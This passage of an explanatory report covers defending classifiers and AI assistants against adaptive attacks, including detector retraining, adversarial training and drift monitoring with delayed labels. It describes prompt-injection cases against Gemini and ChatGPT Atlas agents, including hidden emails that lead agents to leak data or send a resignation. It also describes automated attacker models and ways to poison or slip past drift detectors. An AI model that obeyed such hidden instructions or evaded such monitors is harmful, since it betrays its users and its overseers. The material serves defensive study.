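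The team tested this on six attack strategies and three language models. Given one example of each strategy, the retrained detector cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6 per cent on average, and of altered versions by 93.6 per cent. Across both kinds of attack, about 12 per cent still succeeded without the generated variants, compared with 1.3 per cent with the full set. Rules that a language model wrote to match suspicious text patterns also worked well against new attacks of the same kind, but less well against the altered versions. However, the altered versions were fixed in advance, so the test did not include attackers who studied the new detector and tried to get around it.

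Later systems automated the first step. Yang and colleagues' detector, a model with 137 million weights, measures how far each input is from anything in its training data. Inputs beyond a threshold trigger a small update. In their tests, the detector recognised unfamiliar jailbreaks with about 96 per cent accuracy and typically needed two update steps to reach its best defence against a new one.

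The fullest account of such a system in daily use comes from the security company Sangfor. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company has updated its guardrail since April 2026. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and preparing at least 30 examples. Language models then take about five hours to write some 4,000 training items, half of them harmless. Finally, the system spends about three hours checking the items and removing many of the easy ones, while keeping every item that the current detector classifies wrongly or with low confidence.

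Training takes another six hours, bringing the total to about 16, or 24 when the detector needs an extra round of correction. The company's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours per threat.

A new detector goes live if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and drops by no more than five points on any earlier one. F1 combines the share of attacks caught (recall) with the share of flags that were right (precision) as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If the score is below 90, the system generates new data, and after a second failure a person takes over. Because each version is compared only with the one before, a detector could lose five points on an old threat at every release. At Sangfor, though, the score on the first threat fell only from 96.65 to 96.24 over five further releases. Between the original detector and the last version, scores rose on five of six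 general safety tests and fell by a quarter of a point on the sixth.

In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further help. It failed on attacks in a language in which the data-writing models were too weak. All of this comes from the company itself. The 16 to 24 hours also exclude the time before anyone notices an attack and the wait for release review, and rushing that review can cause other failures. Ming and colleagues also ran the detector from *AdaptiveGuard* on six of the threats. It never reacted to two of them, because the content was harmful but the wording looked ordinary.

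Sangfor keeps a person at the start of the process because an attacker who could feed it false examples could mistrain the detector. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) instead updates its stored knowledge of attacks without human involvement, choosing public datasets partly by their popularity. This saves two hours of staff time per threat, but that seems too little to justify the risk, since popularity is fairly easy to fake.

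The email provider may have more trouble finding examples than using them. Suppose a new parcel scam accounts for 50 messages a day. If users label one message in a hundred at random, they will label one of these every two days and take 60 days to label 30. An analyst who spots a single one can search the log for the rest, or have a language model write variants as Peng and colleagues did, and the provider could have a new detector running the next day. The next retraining of the filter itself could be up to a week away, and waiting for confirmed labels would add another week.

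### Attackers who adapt

Attackers who adapt to a detector have defeated many detectors that did well on fixed tests. Kramár and colleagues concede that their own techniques don't significantly reduce the success of such attacks. Their chosen probe missed 42 per cent of the attacks that another language model had rewritten to get past safeguards.

Defenders' first answer is that nobody should rely on one detector. If two detectors each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of attacks get past both. The second detector adds nothing, however, if it misses the same attacks as the first, so it is better to combine detectors that work differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers, and that the mixed pair stopped more attacks.

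Fast updates shorten the time for which a successful trick remains useful, but only if somebody notices it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this works better against some harms than others. If a single answer could do great damage, repairing the detector the next day may not be enough. Imperfect blocking can still greatly reduce the risk when an attacker needs many answers in a row. Someone with a 60 per cent chance of a full answer at each of ten independent steps has a 0.6 per cent chance of getting all ten. Phishing lies between these cases, since one message can cost a person their savings, but a campaign needs thousands of deliveries to be profitable.

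When a defender acts against accounts, an attacker loses something with each failed attempt. The 2019 tracker closes an account at the first alarm, so its designers measured how many accounts an attacker would lose. A tracker that compares each query with the previous 50 can raise at most one alarm every 51 queries, so an attacker who needs 5,000 queries would lose at most 98 accounts. Replacing them is a serious obstacle if each account needs a verified phone number or a payment, but a small nuisance if each needs only an email address and a program can open free mailboxes.

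None of these measures changes the filter itself, so a phisher who gets past the detectors can still exploit the filter's original weakness.

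## The case for retraining the model when attacks appear

Retraining can remove a weakness from the email provider's filter itself. The correction works wherever the provider uses the model, even if engineers have switched off a detector because it blocked too much. The new filter also does no more computing per message than the old one.

Supporters of retraining also worry that false alarms will add up as defences accumulate. Suppose the provider answers every new campaign with another small detector, and each one wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of harmless mail. After 50 campaigns, the detectors could be holding back up to 2.5 per cent of harmless mail, or about 25,000 messages a day. Sangfor, the company that updates its guardrail within about a day, avoids this by repeatedly retraining one detector, but this is still retraining, only of a smaller model.

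Felipe Almeida wrote on the engineering blog of Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, that "frequent model retraining is the only sustainable solution at scale." His article is undated, but its example charts show figures from 2024. He is writing about models that score loan applications or card payments, where users control some inputs and can profit from a wrong answer. Attackers learn by trial and error which inputs change the score. Engineers who write a rule against each trick end up with a brittle system, and the attackers find another trick anyway. Almeida would rather set up a few guardrails against disasters, accept that some attacks will succeed, and train the next model on those attacks.

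Almeida's own advice goes well beyond retraining, so "only" is too strong. He suggests limiting how often a user can try, delaying the answer, and sorting exact values into broad bands so that a small lie doesn't change the score. He would also drop some inputs that users can easily fake. Dropping an input changes the model too, and it can remove a weakness before anyone has captured an attack. For example, the email provider's filter could stop using the sender's display name, since anyone can type in any name. Almeida gives no figures on how well frequent retraining has worked at Nubank.

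### From a captured attack to a new model

The retraining loop starts with collecting attacks. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists four sources for Google's office software, which includes Gmail and Docs: the company's own red teams, automated attack programs, outside researchers who earn rewards, and attacks published by others. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether they already know it, sort it by technique and type of harm, and assign it to someone to fix. The email provider would also collect phishing messages that users report.

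Engineers should store captured messages apart from ordinary training data until someone has confirmed what they are. They should also set some aside for testing. Google expands each attack into many variants and divides these between a training set and a validation set. All variants of one attack should go into the same set, for the same reason that release tests shouldn't shuffle messages from one campaign.

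Next, someone has to label the messages. An analyst can confirm a captured phishing message in minutes, so the provider doesn't have to wait out the seven-day label delay. Labelling takes more work for a language-model assistant, because each training example needs a full, correct response to a request that contains an attack.

The engineers then mix the attacks with clean data. Fifty messages from a new parcel scam would make up 0.07 per cent of a week's 70,000 labels. Training reduces the average error, and the filter could get all fifty wrong with little effect on that average. Counting each message 20 times would raise the scam's share to about 1.4 per cent. Adding generated variants of the messages has a similar effect, with less repetition. As with detectors, the clean data should include harmless look-alikes, here genuine parcel notices.

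Engineers can train the new model from scratch, but continuing from the current weights is usually faster. They then test it on the captured attacks they set aside, on older attacks and on ordinary mail. Google simulates attacks on its applications with and without the new defence to isolate the effect of the change. Finally, the new model goes through the same release gates as any other.

### What should start a retraining

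A schedule is the simplest trigger for retraining. It needs no alarm and staff can plan around it, but it delays the response to an attack. If a new campaign starts at a random moment, the provider gets the first confirmed labels seven days later, and the next weekly retraining follows after another 3.5 days on average. The total delay averages 10.5 days and can reach 14. Daily retraining would cut the average to 7.5 days but take seven times as much computing, and most of the remaining delay would come from waiting for labels.

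Retraining only when a measured change suggests something is wrong saves computing in quiet weeks. The choice of measure matters. Overall accuracy would be nearly useless for the phishing filter, because phishing makes up only 0.1 per cent of mail, so a filter that let all of it through would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

Almeida recommends watching decisions instead. In one of his examples, a payment company raises an alarm if its rate of refused card purchases over six hours is more than 20 per cent below the previous week's. This works without labels, but it also gives the company no labelled attacks to train on, so retraining immediately might achieve little. When the alarm goes off, Almeida would set a stricter threshold or switch to a fallback model that doesn't use the inputs attackers can fake.

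An incident trigger starts retraining when somebody confirms an attack. The engineers then have real examples and don't need to wait for the weekly run. But the trigger works only for attacks that somebody finds, and retraining after every report would take up nearly all of a team's time. The email provider would probably do best to keep the weekly schedule for gradual changes and also retrain after any confirmed campaign above a certain size.

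### Training on attacks that the defender makes

So far, the loop depends on attackers to supply the examples. In adversarial training, engineers make the attacks themselves and train the model on them, paired with the correct answers. The standard formula is

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

and it is easiest to read from the inside out. Here x is an input, such as an image, y is the correct answer and θ stands for the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker may add a change δ from a permitted set S, for instance by shifting each pixel by no more than 0.25. The inner part, max, looks for the permitted change that does the most damage. E averages that damage over the training data D, and the outer part, min, adjusts the weights to make the average as small as possible.

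Nobody can try every permitted change, so engineers search with a method called projected gradient descent:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L) )

The gradient ∇L shows whether lightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The program moves every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises it. If a pixel moves past the permitted limit, the projection Π returns it to that limit. The program repeats this a set number of times, and the model then trains on the resulting images. Old attacks become less effective as the weights change, so the program has to search again for every batch of images. The fast gradient sign method, one of the two attacks in the pedestrian-detector tests, takes a single large step instead.

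### A classifier that starts its own retraining

In *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps* (May 2026), Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues built adversarial training into an automated pipeline. The pipeline runs on Kubeflow, an open-source platform for training and running models on Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines. Their model was a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection.

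In normal use, Kubeflow trains the network on a trusted dataset and stores it with its baseline accuracy on clean images. The serving program loads the network and compares its accuracy on incoming images with the baseline. If accuracy falls more than 5 per cent below the baseline, the program alerts a separate defence component, which starts a retraining job in Kubeflow. The job loads the existing network and continues training it on attacks generated by projected gradient descent.

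The team attacked the network with the fast gradient sign method at three strengths and varied the strength of the attacks used in retraining. The results below are for cases where the two strengths matched. A transferred attack is one the attacker built against the old network and then tried on the new one.

| Attack strength | Accuracy before retraining | After: transferred attack | After: attack built against the new network | After: clean images |
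|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 64.36% | 94.56% | 92.42% | 99.18% |
| 0.20 | 48.36% | 92.86% | 88.57% | 98.96% |
| 0.25 | 33.43% | 89.40% | 83.27% | 98.83% |

The new network recovered much of the lost accuracy. Even under the strongest attack, it classified about five in six images correctly, up from one in three, and its accuracy on clean images stayed close to 99 per cent.

Bouras and colleagues conclude that retraining should match the strength of the attack or slightly exceed it. Their results show that training on weaker attacks can lead to lower scores. Against an attack of 0.15, a network trained at 0.10 scored 89.66 per cent on attacks built against it, compared with 92.42 per cent after training at 0.15. Exceeding the attack's strength made less difference. At 0.25, the scores after training at 0.20 and 0.25 were only a quarter of a point apart, and training at 0.30 did slightly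 worse than either. The search settings may be part of the reason. Twenty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by only 0.20, so a search that starts from the original image can't reach a limit of 0.25 or 0.30. A random starting point would let it get further, but the paper doesn't say whether the team used one.

Retraining took 42 times as many gradient passes (runs through the network and back) as the original training, assuming the same data and batch size. For each batch of images, the program took 20 attack steps, with one gradient pass each, and used one more pass to update the weights. It also went through the training data 20 times, compared with ten for the original network, so the ratio is (21 × 20) ÷ (1 × 10). At that ratio, a filter that normally took an hour to train would take almost two days, a quarter of the time between weekly releases. Using five attack steps instead of 20 would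 reduce the ratio to 12, but the model would then train on weaker attacks.

The experiment used MNIST, which is small and easy by current standards. The team also tested the new network only with a one-step attack, although they had trained it on a stronger, 20-step one. A determined attacker would use more than one step, so the network's accuracy would probably be lower than reported.

The attacker in the paper's scenario is an insider who can copy the trained network from storage. That person could copy the retrained network as easily as the original, so the 83.27 per cent figure is more relevant than the 89.40 per cent figure. Tighter access rights would also be a simpler defence against this attacker than retraining.

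The trigger would be hard to use elsewhere. The serving program can measure accuracy on incoming images only if it has the correct answers immediately, and the email provider has to wait a week for them. An attack that lowered accuracy by 4 per cent would never set off the alarm. An attacker who set it off repeatedly could make the company pay for one long retraining after another. The team did not include a staged rollout, in which the new network would first handle a small share of requests, or report how long the whole cycle took.

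The program retrains the network on attacks it makes itself from trusted data, and the attacker's images only set off the alarm. This feature is worth copying because it gives the attacker no direct way to poison the retraining. The drawback is that defenders must know what kind of attack they face and be able to produce it.

### How Google retrained Gemini

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so companies find damaging inputs for language models by using other programs, often language models themselves, to write and revise attacks. As in the formula, one program searches for the worst input, and training makes the model better at handling it.

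*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 2.5. In the tests, a user asks the assistant to summarise an email or calendar invitation in which an attacker has hidden instructions. The attack succeeds if the assistant uses one of its tools to send the attacker private information, such as a passport number.

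Shi and colleagues argue that filters around the model don't fix the root cause, which is that the model fails to distinguish instructions it should trust from text it should only read. The team had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and found that resistance to these attacks didn't improve in step with general ability. Some of the versions that were better at following instructions were easier to attack.

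The team built its training data in three steps. It first wrote realistic conversations involving a wide range of tools and private information. Automated attackers then produced thousands of hidden instructions that worked on the model. Finally, to get an example of the right behaviour for each successful attack, the team gave the model an extra warning, let it answer again, and used a classifier to keep only answers that ignored the attack and still did what the user had asked. Answers from the model itself stay close to its normal style, which lowers the risk that training on them makes it worse at other things. The team also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and doesn't need example answers.

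To test whether the training generalised to other tools, the team included the email tool but left out the calendar tool. It then ran three automated attack methods against Gemini 2.0, which had no such training, and against Gemini 2.5. The attackers could adapt to each model.

| Attack method | Email task, Gemini 2.0 | Email task, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar task, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar task, Gemini 2.5 |
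|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (readable text) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic (readable text) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (adds random text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47 per cent, but their figures show that this means percentage points, with the average attack success rate falling from 89 to 42 per cent. Much of the drop comes from Beam Search, which almost stopped working. The two methods that write readable text still succeeded 62 per cent of the time on average, down from 91. TAP's success rate barely fell on the calendar task, and it found its best attack there with half as many queries as against the older model.

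The new model looked much more secure when the team tested it with old attacks. The team used 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, all involving tools absent from the training data. The attacks worked 92 per cent of the time on the old model and 18 per cent on the new one. The paper acknowledges that using these attacks alone would have overestimated the new model's security.

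The comparison can't isolate the effect of the retraining, because Gemini 2.5 differed from 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater ability made readable attacks more effective, which would mean that the training did more good than the table suggests. They cite the model's high score on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots as evidence that the training did no harm, but the score doesn't show whether Gemini 2.5 would have done better without it. Google DeepMind (2025) is more cautious, reporting no significant effect on normal tasks.

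In one test, adding a warning to the end of the prompt worked better than retraining the model. The warning told the model not to reveal private information, and on the calendar task it cut TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 from 100 to 10.8 per cent. Retraining alone left the rate at 94.6 per cent, and the two together brought it down to 6.2. The warning can be a problem when users want the assistant to share private details, and Shi and colleagues think it may have worked because the test was simple, with each attack needing only one tool call. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with making retraining the first defence.

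Other measures around the model did less well. A filter for unnatural text, for example, still let through more than 90 per cent of the best attack's attempts, even when it was set to flag one harmless text in a hundred. The team therefore calls adversarial training necessary but not sufficient. It used the same three attack methods in training and testing, and says it can't quantify the protection against methods it didn't try.

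Google has continued to retrain Gemini as attacks appear. Gavish reported in April 2026 that further training had made Gemini significantly better at noticing and ignoring hidden instructions, but gave no figures. He also accepts that configuration changes, such as blocking a text pattern or restricting how the assistant combines tools, work faster than refreshing a model. Google uses these changes first against immediate threats.

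### How OpenAI retrains against its own attacker

OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. Any email, document or website it reads may contain hidden instructions, and the agent can act on them with the user's accounts. In one OpenAI demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

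OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack the Atlas agent. The attacker proposes a hidden instruction, and a simulator shows what the agent would do, including its private reasoning. The attacker can revise the instruction several times before choosing a final version. Outsiders don't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find attacks before they do.

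This attacker found a new class of attacks in late 2025. OpenAI trained the agent against them, focusing on the cases where it failed, and released the new version to all Atlas users along with stronger safeguards around the model. The company also says it can imitate attacks it sees in real use and feed them into the same loop. It did not publish success rates from before or after the update, or say how long the cycle took. It doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

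Real attacks may also be moving away from the kind that is easiest to train against. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) observes that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks con artists use on people. A model can learn to ignore a crude command to forget its instructions, but a plausible message from a supposed colleague is harder to handle because the agent is meant to act on many messages that look just like it.

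By July, OpenAI had extended the approach from the browser agent to its main models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained by self-play, in which attacker and defenders learn at the same time. GPT-Red is rewarded when an attack works, while the defending models are rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so they gain nothing by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI then used the trained GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6.

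In scenarios it hadn't trained on, GPT-Red found a working attack against the older GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. An early version also found a new type of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. This worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the new model. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct attacks, Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability and no rise in unnecessary refusals.

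Sol failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive in the conversation itself. OpenAI reported that figure, and it measures resistance to the attacker that supplied the training examples, so a different attacker might do better. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI added results in August for instructions hidden in outside content, the main danger for a browser agent. These attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, about 75 times the rate for direct ones. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker who made 20 would have a 54 per cent chance of at least one success.

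Few organisations could copy this programme, because OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as it used for some of its largest post-training runs. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model into a finished product. The email provider's filter is far smaller and cheaper to retrain, and the provider could rent a language model to write test messages.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company tested the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and against its newest automated attackers. To prevent misuse for cyberattacks, OpenAI put more work into training the model itself to refuse, but kept the classifiers around the model and the review of conversations afterwards.

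## Can monitoring tell an attack from ordinary change in time?

Engineers can build a new detector in about a day and retrain the filter in a week or two, but only after somebody has noticed an attack. Monitoring is supposed to help them notice. The email provider can measure messages, scores and account behaviour within minutes, but it has to wait seven days for confirmed labels before it can measure accuracy. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of measurement as running on two clocks, with the label-based one always behind by the label delay.

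### What the provider can measure before labels arrive

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) lists seven kinds of signal a company can watch while it waits for labels. The table applies six of them to the phishing filter and adds query patterns and confirmed accuracy.

| Signal | Available after | Attacks it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as words, links and senders | Minutes | Those that resemble ordinary mail |
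| Spread of the filter's scores | Minutes to hours | Those that get ordinary scores |
| The filter's confidence | Minutes | Those it confidently gets wrong |
| Disagreement between two models | Minutes | Those that fool both |
| Query patterns of each account | Minutes | Those spread over many accounts or prepared offline |
| Complaints and manual reviews | Days to weeks | Those nobody reports |
| Labels that arrive early | Days | Those people are slow to report |
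| Confirmed accuracy | Seven days | Everything in the past week |

A monitoring tool can use the filter's confidence to estimate its accuracy. If the filter gives each of 100 messages a 95 per cent chance of being harmless, the tool can estimate that five of them are phishing. The estimate is only as accurate as the filter's probabilities. If the filter rates a new scam as 99 per cent safe, the estimated accuracy stays high while the real accuracy falls. Solozobov warns that such tools typically overestimate performance in this situation.

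The fast signals all depend on an attack changing something visible. Suppose phishers take over customers' accounts and copy the owners' usual style. The mail looks much as it did last month, but more of it is phishing, so only the relation between the inputs and the right answer has drifted.

Solozobov tested this on 590,540 online payments made over 182 days, 3.5 per cent of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, then made artificial changes to the five later periods. Monitoring inputs, scores and confidence together caught every change that affected the inputs, but missed those that affected only which payments were fraudulent. The perfect detection of input changes means little for real payments, because the changes were artificial and the fraud model was weak. The failure is more general, because a model gives the same scores and confidence when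 its inputs are the same, so monitoring them shows no change.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves a broader limit. Two possible worlds can have the same payments, scores and old labels, even though every payment the system has just approved is honest in one and fraudulent in the other. The company cannot work out which world it is in from the data so far. To say anything about today's risk, it has to assume that the risk has changed by no more than a certain amount since the last labels. That may be reasonable for shopping habits, but an attacker has every reason to exceed that amount.

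### A fivefold rise in phishing that a drift test misses

The population stability index, or PSI, is a common measure of drift, especially in finance. Engineers sort a quantity such as the filter's score into bins. They then compare each bin's current share of the traffic, p, with its share in a reference period, q:

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

The index is zero if nothing has changed, and every shift between bins raises it. A common rule of thumb is to investigate at 0.1. Solozobov gives 0.2 as the usual threshold for a significant shift, but notes that it has little theoretical basis.

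Suppose 90 per cent of the provider's mail normally falls into a low-score bin and 10 per cent into a high-score bin. If phishing then rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of traffic (from 1,000 to 5,000 messages a day), the split moves to 89.6 and 10.4 per cent.

(0.896 − 0.900) × ln(0.896 / 0.900) + (0.104 − 0.100) × ln(0.104 / 0.100) ≈ 0.0002

That is less than a five-hundredth of the 0.1 alarm level. To reach 0.1, about 113,000 messages a day would have to move into the high-score bin, over 100 times the normal amount of phishing. The example also assumes that the filter gives the new messages high scores, which makes the attack easier to detect. If the filter gave them low scores, the high-score bin wouldn't grow.

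Lowering the alarm level doesn't help much. With a million messages a day, the provider can be sure that the difference between 10 and 10.4 per cent isn't due to chance, but ordinary mail varies more than that. If the high-score share rose to 12 per cent every weekend, the index would be about 0.004, more than 20 times its value during the attack. An alarm set low enough to catch the attack would therefore go off every weekend too.

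Drift tests on all traffic can therefore miss rare attacks, however harmful. They do catch attacks that change a large share of the traffic, such as a flood of near-identical messages or an extraction attempt that sends hundreds of thousands of odd queries. They also catch many accidents, such as a broken data feed that leaves a field empty.

### Attacks on the drift test itself

An attacker who knows how a drift test works can plan around it. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out which changes a test misses when it compares two periods of time. If both periods last a week and move forward together, the test can't detect a pattern that repeats every week, because both periods contain the same mix. A phisher who attacked only on Mondays could exploit this, though the test might still detect the start of the campaign, when one period would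 include an attack and the other would not.

Hinder and colleagues confirmed the theory by running each test 500 times on artificial streams of 1,000 data points. A test with a fixed reference period of 100 points failed to detect a repeating change. With a reference period of 150 points, it detected the same change in at least nine runs out of ten. If a system ran both tests, an attacker could avoid detection only by using changes that both tests miss.

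Tests that check each input separately also miss changes in how inputs combine. For example, the share of mail from new senders and the share that asks for payment could both stay constant while far more of the payment requests come from new senders.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tests attacks on a malware classifier and its drift detector together. Each detector judges files individually and ranks a month's files by how far they depart from the training data. Analysts then inspect the top 500, out of about 4,100 Android files or 6,200 Windows files. Malware succeeds only if the classifier labels it harmless and it stays out of the top 500. The attacker knows a tenth of the training data, trains substitute models on it and searches for one alteration that disguises any malware.

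Averaged over 30 runs, the alterations got between 71 and 100 per cent of the malware past the classifier when it had no drift detector. Larger alterations generally worked better, but they could make the malware easier for one drift detector, CADE, to catch. CADE reduces each file to a short list of numbers and measures its distance from the centre of each class, so heavily altered malware stood out. Transcendent, the other detector, measures how far a file lies from the boundary between harmless and malicious. Malware pushed far onto the harmless side could therefore look like a typical harmless file, and some large alterations did better against Transcendent than against CADE.

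The team also tested poisoning. The defender retrained on the files ranked as most unusual, so attackers could influence the training data by submitting harmless, correctly labelled files that contained a hidden pattern. After the defender had trained on 100 of these files, Windows malware with the same pattern got past the classifier 87 to 100 per cent of the time. Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the combined attack on the classifier and drift detector less successful, because the retrained detector placed files with the pattern further from ordinary harmless ones.

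These results support using a drift detector, ideally one that measures distance from known examples. They probably understate what an attacker could do, since no alteration targeted both kinds of model at once. The poisoning tests tend to overstate it, because they assume that every file added for retraining came from the attacker.

### Hostile and natural change

*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, a 2026 paper on network attacks, describes drift (change in the data over time) as permanent in security and partly adversarial, affecting both the attacks and the ordinary traffic around them. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on malware detection, attributes drift mainly to changes in malware, but also to changes in harmless programs.

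The provider needs to know the cause to choose the right response. The filter should learn from the new parcel notices if customs rules have changed, but if someone is poisoning the labels, the newest data is the worst data to train on. Sadeghian and colleagues make the same point about corrupted data, which can be indistinguishable from real drift in a test that counts errors. Their system also checks input quality separately, which requires no labels and can trigger an immediate response. This check is better suited to broken data feeds than to poisoned data, which attackers design to look clean.

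Engineers can exclude some natural change from a comparison by choosing a suitable period. Hinder and colleagues tried this on pressure data from a water network, where demand follows daily and weekly cycles. Their test mainly detected weekends when it used one-day periods, but with one-week periods it mainly detected a leak, which was the intended target. The email provider could likewise compare each Monday with the previous Monday, although this leaves the blind spot that the Monday phisher uses.

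The way the messages change also offers clues. Genuine parcel notices come from established senders, match a public announcement and stay the same when the filter blocks a few. A phishing campaign often relies on new domains or shared servers, and its wording may change within hours of a block. These clues aren't proof, since a phisher can send a campaign from thousands of stolen accounts. Natural change also gives attackers cover, because a real change in customs rules brings genuine notices and scams that copy them in the same week. When that happens, an analyst has to read some of the messages.

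### What late labels cost

Seven days is short compared with delays in other fields. In *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (2025), Sethi, Gupta and colleagues at Mastercard report that fraud labels often arrive one to six months after the payment. They propose a second model that uses other signals to predict when the fraud model is getting worse. Solozobov objects that this method works month by month, which is too slow for daily decisions, and that outsiders can't check it because the data is private.

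Scanning services change their verdicts on malware as they learn more, and *SEED* (2026) cites findings that the labels may take weeks or several months to settle. *SEED* therefore tests waiting one, three and eleven months before using new samples for training. A long wait gives cleaner labels but leaves the model out of date.

In *Towards more realistic evaluations*, Botacin and Gomes measured the effect of delayed labels using DREBIN, a standard collection of Android apps. They fed the apps to a classifier in 250 rounds of 500. They counted each undetected malicious app again in every round until the classifier caught it, and called this total "exposure". With immediate labels, retraining after each detected drift cut exposure by about half. Every delay raised exposure, which was 50 per cent higher when labels came 81 rounds late with one drift test, or 61 rounds late with another. With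 longer delays, the classifier did no better than one that never retrained. Botacin and Gomes treated retraining as instant, so these figures exclude the time it takes.

They also tried provisional labels from a second classifier, which the system replaced when the real labels arrived. These made up for short delays but helped less with long ones. Meta uses a similar method to predict which customers won't pay. *Mind the gap*, a paper on that work, reports that training on early signs of nonpayment raised revenue significantly in a live test, even though those signs are less reliable than the final outcome. Customers who fall behind on payments usually aren't trying to corrupt the model, but a phisher who knew which early signs the provider used could fake them.

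A model's own decisions can also keep labels from arriving. If users seldom open their junk folders, the provider will rarely learn about harmless mail that the filter blocked. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this from simple delay. If neither the timing nor the choice of labels depends on the model's decision or the true answer, estimates of accuracy are late but otherwise sound. If either does, the estimates can stay wrong however long the provider waits.

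### How many alerts are real

A drift alarm shows only that something has changed among a million messages. A detector that classifies individual messages gives staff specific ones to investigate, but because attacks are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alerts. The table shows the results for two false positive rates, assuming the detector catches 95 per cent of the 1,000 daily attacks and staff spend two minutes on each alert.

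| | 1% false positive rate | 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts a day | 950 | 950 |
| False alerts a day | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 9% | 49% |
| Staff time a day | 365 hours | 65 hours |

With eight-hour shifts, the first detector would need about 46 people a day and the second about eight. Staff who find nothing in ten out of eleven alerts will soon start to skim them. Almeida warns of this alert fatigue, which is one reason he prefers alarms based on decisions. An attacker can also cause it on purpose, as in OpenSSF's scenario of repeated drift alerts. Tan, Shih and Yang (2025) of American Express write in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that controlling false alarms on very large datasets is extremely challenging when labels come late.

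Even with no false alerts, reviewing the 950 true ones would take 32 hours. Grouping similar messages would probably save more time than reducing false alerts, since one decision could then cover a whole campaign.

The number of alerts is itself a useful signal, but it rises only for attacks that the detector recognises. If phishing rose to 5,000 messages a day and the better detector still caught 95 per cent, alerts would nearly triple, from 1,949 to 5,745. The provider would notice that on the first day, even though the PSI had barely moved.

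### Ways to notice sooner

Analysts can label a random sample of messages on the day they arrive. This shortens the label delay and avoids the bias of user reports, but when attacks are rare, analysts must label many messages to find one. If the filter lets through 100 phishing messages a day, about one in 10,000 delivered, auditing 1,000 messages a day would take 33 hours of analysts' time daily and find one phishing message every ten days on average. If a new campaign raised the number getting through to 500 a day, the audit would find one every two days, and it could take weeks to be sure that anything had changed.

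The provider can find more of the missed messages by auditing suspicious groups more heavily. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed messages are among the 10,000 highest-scoring messages the filter let through. A daily audit of 1,000 of those 10,000 would find about eight. The provider should still check some of the other mail at random, because a campaign that gets low scores would never appear in the suspicious group.

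Deng used past transactions to simulate audits in a system that may decide automatically only where recent audits show a low enough risk. In one set of online payments, with labels arriving three days late, auditing 5 per cent of payments meant that people had to review 27.0 per cent of all payments. Auditing 10 per cent lowered this share to 23.2 per cent, because the extra evidence let the system decide more cases alone. Auditing 30 per cent added enough work to raise it to 37.6 per cent. Delay also made the audits less useful. In a set of card payments, there was enough evidence for an automatic decision 25.4 per cent of the time with immediate labels, but only 2.9 per cent of the time with labels seven hours late.

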